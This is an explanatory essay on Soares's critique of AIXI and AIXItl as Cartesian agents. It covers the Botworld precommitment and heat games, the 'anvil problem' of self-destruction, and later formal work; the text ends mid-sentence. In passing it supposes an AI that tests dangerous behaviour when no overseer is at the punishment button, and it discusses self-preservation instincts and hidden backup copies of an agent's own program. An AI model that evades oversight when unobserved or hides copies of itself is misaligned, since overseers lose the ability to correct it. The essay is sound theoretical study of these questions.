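# Soares's "Failures of an Embodied AIXI" and the limits of Cartesian agent models

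## What is AIXI, and why did MIRI examine it in 2014?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent has unlimited computing power and starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings. It learns from what it observes, and at each moment it takes the action with the highest expected reward over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter offered it as a precise statement of the goal of AI research rather than a design to build.

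In June 2014, Nate Soares published "Failures of an Embodied AIXI" on the forum LessWrong. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares argued that AIXI stops being ideal once it runs on a machine inside the world it acts on. His objection was that AIXI's equation gives it no way to reason about self-modification, meaning changing the program that will choose its later actions.

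### The player outside the game

AIXI interacts with its environment in a loop. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back a percept consisting of an observation and a reward (a number). The agent's policy is the rule that maps the history of actions and percepts to the next action. Shane Legg and Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guesses.

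AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose brain is outside the game. AIXI's actions likewise respond to what it sees, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

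Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds this separation into the formal model. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines (simple abstract computers) that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot access. Real computers have no such tape, because other things in the world can read, overheat or rewrite their memory. The Cartesian assumption is that the agent and environment interact only through the two shared tapes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this "decoupled agency". Hutter's papers do describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that the two exchange signals.

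### Betting on simple worlds

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so AIXI treats every computable environment as possible, meaning every environment some program could simulate, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The Solomonoff prior of a string is the probability that a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when its input is a series of fair coin flips. Any particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

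*Universal Intelligence* gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. The rule "2k", which gives 10, is far shorter, so it has a higher prior probability.

Solomonoff proved that this scheme learns to predict data from any computable probability distribution. The squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, has a finite expected value, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses one variant of the definition, which starts from a weighted mixture of probability distributions instead of a sum over programs. For sequence prediction, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

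### The equation

AIXI joins this prior to ordinary planning. At step *k*, with a lifetime of *m* steps, it outputs

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. It reads most easily from the right.

- The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment, and *U* is the universal machine that runs it on the agent's actions. The last sum collects every program whose output matches the percepts so far plus one imagined continuation, and weights each by 2 to the minus its length ℓ(q). Programs that contradict the history drop out. That is all learning amounts to here.
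- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The lifetime *m* is a choice the designer has to make, since the theory does not supply it.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might send back.
- Each "max" picks the best action available at that future step, and "arg max" on the far left returns the action to take now.

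In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called this a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but granted that it is more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

The alternation of "max" and Σ matters most for Soares's argument, and a game with two steps is enough to show it. Take a playground slide, loosely adapted from one in *Universal Intelligence*, and two buttons, *stay* and *go*. Staying at the bottom pays 0.3 per step. Pressing *go* at the bottom means climbing, which pays nothing but shows the agent whether the slide is dry or wet. At the top, *go* means sliding down, which pays 1 on a dry slide and 0 on a wet one, while *stay* pays 0.2 for the view. Suppose that just two programs fit the history, one with a dry slide and one with a wet slide, and that the wet one is two bits longer. Their weights stand at four to one, so the agent gives "dry"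 a probability of 0.8. The two opening moves then come out as follows:

- *stay*: 0.3 + max(0.3, 0) = 0.6
- *go*: 0 + 0.8 × max(1, 0.2) + 0.2 × max(0, 0.2) = 0.84

AIXI presses *go*. The formula assigns a probability to the state of the slide. For the second button press, it takes whichever button is better in each case and includes no probability that the agent, once at the top, will press *go*. Hutter's notation makes this explicit, since actions always appear as conditions on which percepts depend and never as events with their own probability.

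Now suppose that a technician will replace the agent's program after the first step with one that always presses *stay*. Climbing is then worth 0.2 and staying put is worth 0.6, so the right opening move is *stay*. With the same two hypotheses about the slide, AIXI still calculates 0.84 for *go*, because it takes a "max" at every later step, as if the agent will still be maximising. Soares makes this point when he says that AIXI assumes it will continue being AIXI. The closest AIXI can come to representing the swap is a program *q* in which the world stops responding to the buttons. A separate dispute, over whether AIXI "might drop an anvil on itself" (in the words of the Alignment Forum post *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*), depends on how good a substitute that is.

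### What "optimal" means

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI has the highest score of any policy, more or less by construction.

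AIXI has the best average score over all computable environments under the Solomonoff weights, but some other agent may well do better in a particular environment. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?". For the first twelve rounds, every "yes" earns the note, so any sensible player says "yes" in the thirteenth, and the man shoots whoever says it. A dimmer player who had missed the pattern might have survived. Hutter also showed that the strong error bounds for pure prediction have no counterpart for agents that act.

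The measure is still in use. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper from June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of a scale, with human-level AI and superintelligence below it. They do not apply the score literally, and they identify a defect relevant to Soares's complaint. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain it.

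### AIXItl, the computable version

AIXI's defenders can easily answer any story about building AIXI by pointing out that it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Soares therefore directed his criticism mainly at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each at most *t* units of computing time per step. These programs are candidate policies, not candidate environments, and each must output an action and an estimate of its future reward.

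Without a check, the winner would be whichever program gave the highest estimate of its own reward, even if the estimate was wrong. Hutter's AIXItl therefore admits a program only if a formal proof, no longer than a third limit, shows that the program's estimate never exceeds its expected reward under the Solomonoff weights. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Before the first step, go through every string up to the proof limit, pick out the valid proofs, and keep the programs they vouch for. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
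2. At each step, run all the surviving programs on the history so far. A program that fails to answer within time *t* gets an estimate of zero.
3. Perform the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and repeat.

The computation time per step grows as *t* × 2ˡ. With *l* at 300 bits, the factor 2ˡ is already about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The search through proofs, which happens once at the start, takes even longer. AIXItl is computable in the sense that it would eventually finish, but it is far too slow to be practical.

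Hutter claims that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent". In the technical sense of "effectively" used here, one program ranks at least as high as another if its reward estimate is at least as high after every possible history. The theorem therefore compares estimates proven not to overstate reward, rather than the rewards programs actually earn. As Hutter acknowledges, it doesn't cover a program that acts brilliantly but cannot prove a good bound on its own reward within the proof limit. AIXItl also isn't one of the *t*-bounded agents it outranks, since it uses about 2ˡ times as much computing time as they do.

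The "reward it can really expect" is also restricted to the two-tape loop, where a policy affects the world only through its actions. Two programs that always choose the same actions count as equally good there, even if one generates more heat or has source code that alarms other agents. Soares claims that AIXItl loses its superiority over *l*- and *t*-bounded agents when the agents are part of the environment, where such differences can matter. AIXItl may follow a different candidate program at every step, but the outer procedure that selects the program never changes.

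### MIRI's toy models and Botworld

In 2014 nobody had a clear path to artificial general intelligence, so MIRI had no system to make safe. Soares and a colleague, Benja Fallenstein, thought they could still make progress on some of the relevant problems by studying formally specified toy models. They cared most about agents that rewrite themselves. An AI going through an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier, would have to take on new computing resources and overhaul its own architecture without losing its original goals. AIXI was the best-developed model of general intelligence available, but it offered no way to describe any of this. Soares did not fault Hutter, who had not designed AIXI for this purpose, and agreed that an agent as powerful as AIXI might never need to make itself smarter. But he argued that agents can have other reasons to change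 their own code.

To make such cases concrete, Soares and Fallenstein built MIRI's *Botworld*, a small artificial world released in 2014. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update together in discrete steps under fixed rules. Cells can hold robots and valuable items. A player programs a robot in advance and is scored on the value of whatever the robots in the player's home cell are carrying when the game ends.

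Each robot in Botworld contains a register machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of numbered slots. One register holds the program, one receives input about what just happened in the robot's cell, and one holds the robot's next command, such as to move or to lift or drop an item. A robot can also spend its turn inspecting another robot to see the exact contents of all that robot's registers. An agent may therefore gain or lose because of how it computes an action, as well as because of the action itself.

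The obvious way to run AIXItl on such a robot is to have the input register supply its percepts and the output register carry its actions. The remaining registers, including those that hold AIXItl's own program, are then part of the world. Any robot can read them, but AIXItl's actions cannot change them. Soares's main game depends on this, because the trading partner reads the robot's registers before agreeing to trade. The post's other game needs a partner that can detect the heat from a hard computation, which Botworld does not model.

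## What do the post's two games show, and do they reveal a fault in AIXI?

Soares acknowledged that anyone can invent a world that punishes one particular agent, so he wanted games that do not target AIXItl specifically and that a sufficiently rational agent ought to win. In a cruder attempt from an earlier LessWrong discussion, a robot gives its treasure only to a visitor whose code is the smallest program that never acts. A reader objected that AIXI is a learner and should not be expected to win a short game on its first try. In the published version, the players repeat the game as often as AIXItl needs.

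### The Precommitment game

The game takes place on a Botworld grid of two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100, and its shields are too strong for Rob to break in time. Only cargo in the home cell counts at the end, so Rob can secure $1 by staying there. Rob can get the $100 only by trading. Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if Rob commits to dropping its own in the same step.

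Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl to find out whether Rob will honor the trade, so it checks the first eight of Rob's registers and trades only if they hold a particular arrangement. Omega may reject robots that would have traded honestly, but it never accepts one that would cheat.

The arrangement relies on a detail of Botworld. At each step, the simulator empties a robot's output register just before running its program. A program can therefore write a command there and then loop until the register is empty, which amounts to doing nothing until the next step. Soares calls this a wait loop. Counting from zero, the first three registers are for the program, the input and the output, and the other five must contain the following:

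- Register 3: nothing.
- Register 4: the command to drop the cargo.
- Register 5: a wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends.
- Register 6: a short program that copies the command from register 4 to the output and then runs register 7.
- Register 7: another wait loop, which may run any code at all when it ends.

A robot in this state will drop its cargo on the next turn and do nothing else until that turn is over. After that it is free. The winning play is then:

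1. Rob moves right.
2. Rob waits with its registers in order while Omega inspects them.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. The wait loop in register 7 ends, and the code that follows it picks up the $100.
5. Rob moves left, back home.

Soares first announced the game in *Exploring Botworld*, where he invited readers to write a winning program and pointed them to a file with a solution. The solution is a very small program with a fixed list of moves. Soares called it "hardly a rational agent", since it learns nothing and would be useless in any other game.

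### Why AIXItl never gets the $100

Suppose Rob runs AIXItl instead, and Rob's memory carries over between rounds. The reward at the end of each round is the value of the cargo in the left cell, or zero if Rob is elsewhere. Rob may also inspect Omega's program. After enough rounds, AIXItl could have a very good model of what Omega responds to.

AIXItl still could not satisfy Omega, because its actions can change only the output register. Even if it drops its cargo at the right moment in every round, Omega will keep the $100, because Omega decides based on the registers it inspected a step earlier. The best AIXItl can do is learn to stay at home with its $1. More computing power would not help, and Soares notes that even the full AIXI would fail in a version of Botworld that could run it.

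AIXItl loses this game because Omega pays only robots that are about to stop deliberating for a turn, and none of AIXItl's actions will make Rob do that. The loss does not require AIXItl to believe anything false. It assumes that it will go on maximising, which is true here because Rob runs AIXItl from beginning to end.

### The HeatingUp game

Soares granted that a trading partner who reads source code and insists on a specific form is unrealistic. In his second game, the partner only needs to measure heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with Rob's first:

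| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which heats Rob's hardware. Omega defects if and only if Rob heats up, so Rob can never get the payoff of 3 for exploiting Omega. A robot that stays cool and cooperates gets 2, and a program with the single instruction "cooperate" is enough to do this. AIXItl runs a vast number of candidate programs before every action, so it is always hot and gets 1, even if it chooses to cooperate.

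One commenter suggested that Rob could deliberately run hot in every round, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature, and cooperate most of the time. This tactic can work if Omega simply wants a high score. Suppose Rob exploits Omega in a fraction *p* of the rounds. Omega then averages 2(1 − *p*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate as long as *p* is below one half. Rob averages 2 + *p*, which is better than honest cooperation. But the Omega in Soares's game always defects against a hot robot, even when cooperating would score higher, so the tactic earns Rob only 1.

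### What Soares concluded

Soares took the games to show that AIXItl loses its claimed superiority once agents are part of their environment. In the Precommitment game, a tiny program earns a hundred times as much as AIXItl.

A defender of AIXI could answer that nobody meant it to be built. On this view, AIXI is a standard for judging real agents by how close they come to what it would do on an impossibly powerful computer outside the world. Soares replied that the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which formalises this comparison, also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. The measure therefore does not directly apply to embodied agents, and he did not know how to adapt it in general. He concluded that building general intelligence is not just a matter of finding better approximations of AIXI.

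Soares thought that a physical AIXItl would be "an extraordinarily powerful agent", and he described AIXI as a useful model that leaves out one part of the problem. In the comments he added that he was not condemning Solomonoff induction. An agent inside the universe cannot use it to get a perfect model of that universe, but he thought it would give one of the best computable approximations available. He questioned whether Solomonoff induction starts from the right prior. At least one critic had no objection to this, and had come to defend AIXI against a different charge, that it could never learn certain facts about its own body.

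### Is the wiring at fault?

Other readers thought that Soares had blamed the wrong component. One argued that a robot running AIXItl has two parts, one that computes AIXItl's output and a "router" that turns this output into the robot's actions. A bad router can make any program fail. If it could not pass on the command to move right, for example, no program would ever reach Omega. On this view, the remedy is to let the router write AIXItl's output into Rob's other registers, without changing AIXItl.

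Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that AIXItl fails only because its source code is an output that its output channel does not control. If AIXItl ran on a computer outside Botworld and its action was to choose Rob's entire program, it could write one that wins. But any agent that people build will be inside the world it acts on.

Soares did not accept that the rewired robot would still be running AIXItl. Once the output can overwrite the program, the machine may stop following AIXI's equation after the first step, and the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply to it. For example, AIXI's predictions are known to improve as it receives more data, but nobody can guarantee this for a machine that may already have replaced itself with something that makes no predictions. This was Soares's main answer to his critics, and it is a strong one against the simplest rewiring. With output-only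 wiring, AIXItl is right to assume that it will go on maximising, but it cannot meet Omega's demand. Direct access to its own program would let it meet the demand but would make that assumption false.

AlexMennen, a commenter, also expected the rewired agent to do badly, because it would probably make itself useless before it learned how its registers work. But any agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings runs this risk, whether or not it resembles AIXI. Soares's small program wins because someone who knew the rules wrote it, not because it understands itself better.

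That objection limits what the Precommitment game can prove. A single better program is enough to refute the claim that AIXItl beats every program of its size, so Soares's point about optimality stands. But the game does not show that a general learner could win where AIXItl loses. Soares gave no example of such a learner, only the intuition that it should be possible for an intelligent agent to win.

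### A backup copy

Another reader proposed an arrangement that would let AIXItl rewrite the robot and still remain AIXItl:

1. Give the contents of Rob's registers to a "virtual" AIXItl as its observation.
2. Treat the virtual AIXItl's output as a new program for the robot.
3. Save a backup of the current machine where the new program cannot reach it.
4. Run the new program, with an added instruction at the end to reload the backup.

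The new programs would have to be in a language that guarantees that every program finishes, so that the robot always returns to AIXItl.

This seems to pass Omega's test, because Omega inspects only the first eight registers and the backup can sit in a higher one. Register 7 may run any code after its wait loop, including the instruction to reload. AIXItl would write the required arrangement, both robots would drop their cargo, and the backup would return in time for AIXItl to pick up the $100 and go home. However, the wait loop ends only when the simulator empties the output register, so a language whose programs always finish unaided would forbid it. Such a language would need a built-in instruction to wait for the next step. AIXItl would also have to discover the right arrangement, but it can read Omega's code, and reloading the backup would undo most of its bad guesses.

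The scheme works because it makes AIXI's assumption about itself true again. AIXItl makes every decision, whatever Rob runs between decisions. Soares's statement that no AIXItl can win therefore holds for the wiring he described, in which AIXItl controls only the output register, but not for every way of putting AIXItl in a robot.

The proposal has limits, some of which its inventor pointed out. AIXItl has no control over the backup and does not model its own possible death. Other things could damage the backup, and a stricter Omega could refuse to trade with any robot that keeps one. The proposal would help less in HeatingUp, because AIXItl has to do its heavy computation before it can choose a quiet program to run. It could get the payoff of 2 only if it made that choice early enough to cool down before Omega checked.

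Soares allowed that someone could probably build a useful variant of AIXItl that has access to its own program, but he considered this "a pretty backwards way to go about studying self-modification" when researchers could start from a model designed for the purpose. The games do not show whether this judgement about where to spend research time is right.

### Is the standard too high?

The reader who blamed the router also argued that people would do no better, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will or stop it giving off heat. Soares replied that a human limitation does not excuse an ideal agent from the same test. Another commenter doubted that humans would fail, because a person who needed to prove that they were not thinking hard could sit in an ice bath or take a sedative, and others could check.

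Another objection was that "failure" is the wrong word. Many nuclear reactors are designed so that the reaction tends to slow down as they heat up, and one reader remarked that this is a failure only in the sense of failing to be a bomb. Likewise, designers may want an AI that cannot rewrite itself. This objection doesn't affect whether AIXItl is optimal, but it does show that an agent can be safer because it falls short of an ideal.

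Readers also questioned how optimal AIXItl was to begin with. Soares quoted Hutter's claim in its broad form, and one commenter objected that the theorem covers only programs with a proven bound on their own reward. The theorem also applies only within the two-tape loop, so the games refute a common reading of it but not the theorem itself.

The following year, Leike and Hutter (2015) weakened the case for AIXI's optimality with an argument that doesn't require AIXI to be part of its environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* examines the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language that determines how long each hypothesis is. This choice changes the error bounds for pure prediction only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter found that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also found that an agent's Legg-Hutter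 score depends entirely on this choice.

They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. AIXI shares this property with an agent that always presses the same button. In their view, these results undermine all the existing optimality properties of AIXI. The results make Soares's attack on AIXItl's superiority look less dramatic, but they also support, for unrelated reasons, his conclusion that approximating AIXI is not the whole problem.

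### The box with a thermometer

Soares (2015) returned to the heating game in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, replacing Omega with a simple device, a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but to do this the agent has to reverse a hash (a function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo). The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys itself and the reward is 0. Whether a clever agent could compute X without overheating depends on its hardware.

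Soares used this version to argue that the Legg-Hutter measure cannot represent the problem. Suppose two agents both choose P, one after a moment's computation and the other after so much that the box destroys itself. The first gets 1 and the second gets 0. The Legg-Hutter measure must give them the same score because their actions are the same. The argument works only if heat depends on how the agent reached its choice. If X always overheated the agent and P never did, an ordinary environment that gave a reward of 1 for P and 0 for X would describe the game.

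A reader asked why the agent couldn't have heat sensors and learn from them. Soares answered that an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score might well succeed if it had a channel for controlling its heat, but that AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. With a sensor, AIXItl would learn that it is hot at every step but could do nothing about it.

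Ten years later, Cole Wyeth, a self-described AIXI enthusiast, made a similar criticism in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025). He quotes the game with the box, so he is criticizing the 2015 version rather than the original with Omega. He takes Soares to be arguing that AIXI could never conceive of thinking as a cause of heat, and he finds the example "not very good". He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn their effects on its surroundings, including heat. If it has no such control, the game is somewhat unfair to it, but with experience it will still predict that it is about to heat up.

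The 2015 report makes a narrower claim than the one Wyeth attacks, since it uses the box to show a gap in the measure and does not discuss what AIXI could learn about heat. Soares and Wyeth are also discussing different machines. Soares is right about AIXItl, which cannot choose how much it computes, and Wyeth is right that a practical approximation might well choose how long to think. Wyeth himself says that the answer depends on which part of the machine one counts as AIXI.

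Wyeth suggests a better test, in which the hardware gets so hot that the robot performs actions it did not choose. He argues that AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler example, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. However often this happened, AIXI would go back into such a room, each time with a plan that relied on behaving properly inside.

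## Could AIXI learn that damage to its hardware matters?

Both of Soares's games concern what AIXItl can control. A different objection, which his post never makes, is that AIXI would do nothing to protect the computer it runs on, because it cannot represent that computer as the source of its choices. This objection goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In a comment quoted on the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Anvil Problem*, he predicted that sooner or later AIXI and AIXItl would each drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens".

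### A world with no place for the agent

Rob Bensinger developed the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* in March 2014, three months before Soares's post. He wrote it as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

Each hypothesis in AIXI's class is a program that takes in actions and prints percepts. Such a program can describe, in any level of detail, a robot with a computer in its head and an anvil that flattens both. But the program always receives the actions from outside, so no hypothesis represents them as the output of the computer in the robot's head. In Bensinger's terms, AIXI can consider every "physical" hypothesis about how the world could be, but not every "indexical" hypothesis about how AIXI could be located in it.

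When people see others die or take drugs, they draw conclusions about themselves because they think they are the same kind of thing. Bensinger argued that AIXI could not do this even if it met an exact twin. For the same reason, Bensinger expected that AIXI would not expect better hardware to improve its decisions, and so would see no point in upgrading.

Xia suggests adding hypotheses in which AIXI dies, by allowing programs that halt or print a special symbol that nothing may follow. Bensinger answers that AIXI would still consider death unlikely. All its data come from before the anvil falls. For any program that prints those data and then halts, a shorter one prints the same data and continues, because the instruction to halt takes extra bits. Both programs fit the data, so AIXI gives more weight to the shorter one.

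The commenter Cyan doubted that the shorter program exists, because a program that simulates physics would need a special exception to keep sending camera images after the camera is destroyed. Another reader replied that every program in the class already treats AIXI's machine as special, because it has to specify where in the simulated world to read off the percepts. Both points seem right. The program's output after that place is destroyed depends on how the program identifies the place, and neither commenter worked this out.

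AIXI may not need Xia's patch. Some programs in its class loop forever without printing another percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still discusses this interpretation. The 2016 paper proves that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a death state where the reward is zero forever. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they run from −1 to 0, in which case an agent that knows its environment will seek death.

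According to Wyeth, the current definition of AIXI does not assume that percepts continue, though the older formula does. Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot conceive of death is therefore too strong for the current version. But AIXI can have death among its hypotheses without having learned that anvils cause it.

Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff induction with what he and Yudkowsky called naturalized induction. AIXI connects its experience to the world by one fixed rule, which is that its sensations are the program's output. A naturalized agent would weigh combinations of a simple physical universe and a simple "bridge hypothesis" about which events in that universe are its own sensations and calculations. It could then learn that its thinking happens on a particular chip and infer that it will stop thinking if the chip breaks. Bensinger admitted that the proposal was informal and that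 nobody had shown such a prior would do better.

One reader thought that updateless decision theory had already solved the problem. An updateless agent considers what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain output, including the effects on every machine running that algorithm. Yudkowsky replied that the theory dealt with at most one aspect of the problem and did not settle how likely each universe is, or how an agent finds the processes in that universe that match its own.

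### The dispute under Soares's post

The argument started again in the comments on Soares's post, although Soares said he was not making a claim there about what Solomonoff induction could learn. Cyan argued that human learning is computable, so if people can learn that they have bodies, some program in AIXI's class must be able to make the same predictions. Suppose AIXI's camera faces a mirror. The programs that best predict the images will contain a robot that affects the world only through an actuator, such as a motor. They will also predict that AIXI's decisions stop having effects once something crushes the actuator, and Cyan thought this was all AIXI needed to know.

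Another critic, V_V, pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds where actions it takes after a certain moment have no effect. In these worlds, another part of the environment, the "successor", takes control of whatever AIXI's output used to control. AIXI can influence what happens after the switch only by shaping the successor beforehand.

AlexMennen replied that AIXI is uncomputable, so a successor inside a hypothesis, which must be computable, can never be AIXI. Soares stressed that AIXI plans as if it will choose all its later actions, whatever happens to the machine. He wrote that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its own calculations, but it "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them.

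Timing was also a problem, because AIXI would come to expect a successor after seeing one take over, and by then it would have lost control. The successor worlds would help only if they dominated AIXI's predictions before the first takeover, when simpler worlds fit the data just as well.

Partway through the exchange with Soares, Cyan tried to describe a program that simulates AIXI's whole body. In the simulation, light enters the robot's camera and sets the voltages on the computer's input wires, but the chain of cause and effect stops before the output wire, whose voltage the program takes from AIXI's choice. "Found the Cartesian boundary!" Cyan wrote. After rereading an introduction to AIXI, Cyan became unsure again, thinking that the program might simulate the output wire too and that AIXI might discard any planned action that does not match it.

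AIXI's equation supports the first reading, since every program receives the actions as input and no term compares them with a simulated wire. The boundary also helps explain why the two sides found it so hard to agree. A crushed motor lies between the output wire and the world, so AIXI can learn about it like any other fact. A crushed processor lies behind the wire, and in the simplest simulation the damage makes no difference because the actions keep arriving. A longer program could add a rule that a damaged processor garbles the actions, but AIXI would need evidence for that rule.

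A reader of Bensinger's dialogue described a case in which AIXI could safely get some evidence about its hardware. AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place, so it can learn how losing a machine affects it before it loses the last one.

V_V thought the hard part was learning in a non-ergodic environment, where some mistakes are irreversible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into a corner can make the level unwinnable. AIXI can still act in such an environment, but it is no longer guaranteed to eventually do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. AlexMennen agreed, but noted that no agent does well in every environment of this kind, because an action that leads to permanent punishment in one may be the only way to avoid it in another. V_V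 suggested giving AIXI an instinct for self-preservation, or a guardian to keep it safe until it has learned enough.

If AIXI has to judge an irreversible act before seeing its result, its judgment depends heavily on its prior, which fits Soares's view that the problem lies there. Bensinger made a similar point in reply to Cyan. He granted that AIXI's class includes programs that could advise it on how to behave like a naturalized agent, but thought they would start with too little weight. This claim is weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that AIXI could never learn to protect itself.

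### Pain, parents and souls

Three AIXI researchers commented on Bensinger's work, and he posted their answers without their names. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and seeing only black, with the worst possible reward, forever. AIXI considers every computable version of this scenario. It might drop the anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might any learner, including a human.

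The same researcher treated damage to AIXI's chip as one more fact about the environment. If, after step 718, choosing one action has the effect of another, AIXI sees the robot stretch out its right arm instead of its left. The class of environments it considers already includes a computable one that behaves this way. A second researcher thought that, with suitable experience, AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying could come arbitrarily close to 1, and that this claim should be formally proved or disproved.

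The first researcher also expected people to teach AIXI about danger as parents teach children, by giving it very low rewards for risky behaviour. Bensinger's dialogue contains several objections to this. AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, and they may be wrong. Small punishments near the edge of a cliff would not rule out a huge reward at the bottom. AIXI would also notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button, so it would have reason to test the edge when nobody was there.

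Sensors on the robot could send a pain signal without anyone at the button, lowering the reward whenever something threatened its body. AIXI would learn to avoid these signals long before it knew what caused them, and the designers would not have to explain to it which part of the world is its body. Bensinger replied that pain does not stop people from texting while driving. He also distinguished mistakes due to inexperience, which any learner makes, from mistakes due to a bad prior, which count against AIXI as an ideal. He agreed with Cyan that small children would make anvil-like mistakes if their parents let them, but thought the key question was "whether AIXI ever grows up into a consistently rational agent".

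According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter argues that people long believed they had immaterial souls and still mostly got along fine. He also expects AIXI to form a model of its body by watching itself act, much as people can see their own hands when they write.

One reader objected that people have pain to protect them, whatever they believe about souls. People born without it often injure themselves severely, and some die. Wyeth accepted that a pain signal would be wise. The history of human dualism therefore shows that dualists can survive with the help of pain and parents, but not that AIXI could manage unaided, as Hutter needs to show. But as Wyeth has pointed out, being unable to assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself does not prove that it would destroy itself.

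### Treating tampering as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about the anvil problem. People can put electrodes in a brain, see behaviour change and conclude that thinking is physical. Wyeth doubted that AIXI could discover the same about its own hardware. AIXI's definition doesn't specify what it does after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen, and the two eventually found that they had been making different assumptions about this.

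Such histories arise through what Wyeth calls action corruption, physical interference that makes the action performed differ from the action chosen. The simplest way to extend AIXI's definition is to have it take the recorded actions as given. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the rules from the friend's bad choices. If electrodes make AIXI's robot swerve, AIXI likewise learns what swerving leads to, but not that anything made the robot swerve. The researcher's answer about step 718 works if AIXI's history contains the action it chose, but if the history contains the action the robot performed, it has no record of the interference.

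Wyeth and Hutter therefore devised a variant that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It ignores the recorded actions. At each step, it uses only its percepts to recompute, in order from the first, every action AIXI would have chosen so far. It then plans as if it had taken those actions. When the robot swerves, hardened AIXI computes that it chose to go straight, but its camera shows a swerve, so it has to find a hypothesis that accounts for both.

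Wyeth proved a theorem about this agent. Let μ be an environment, and let *f* be a rule that gives the probability of each performed action, given the chosen action and the history. Now build *f* into the environment. The altered environment, μ_f, receives the chosen action, uses *f* to replace it with a performed one, and responds to that as μ would. Then

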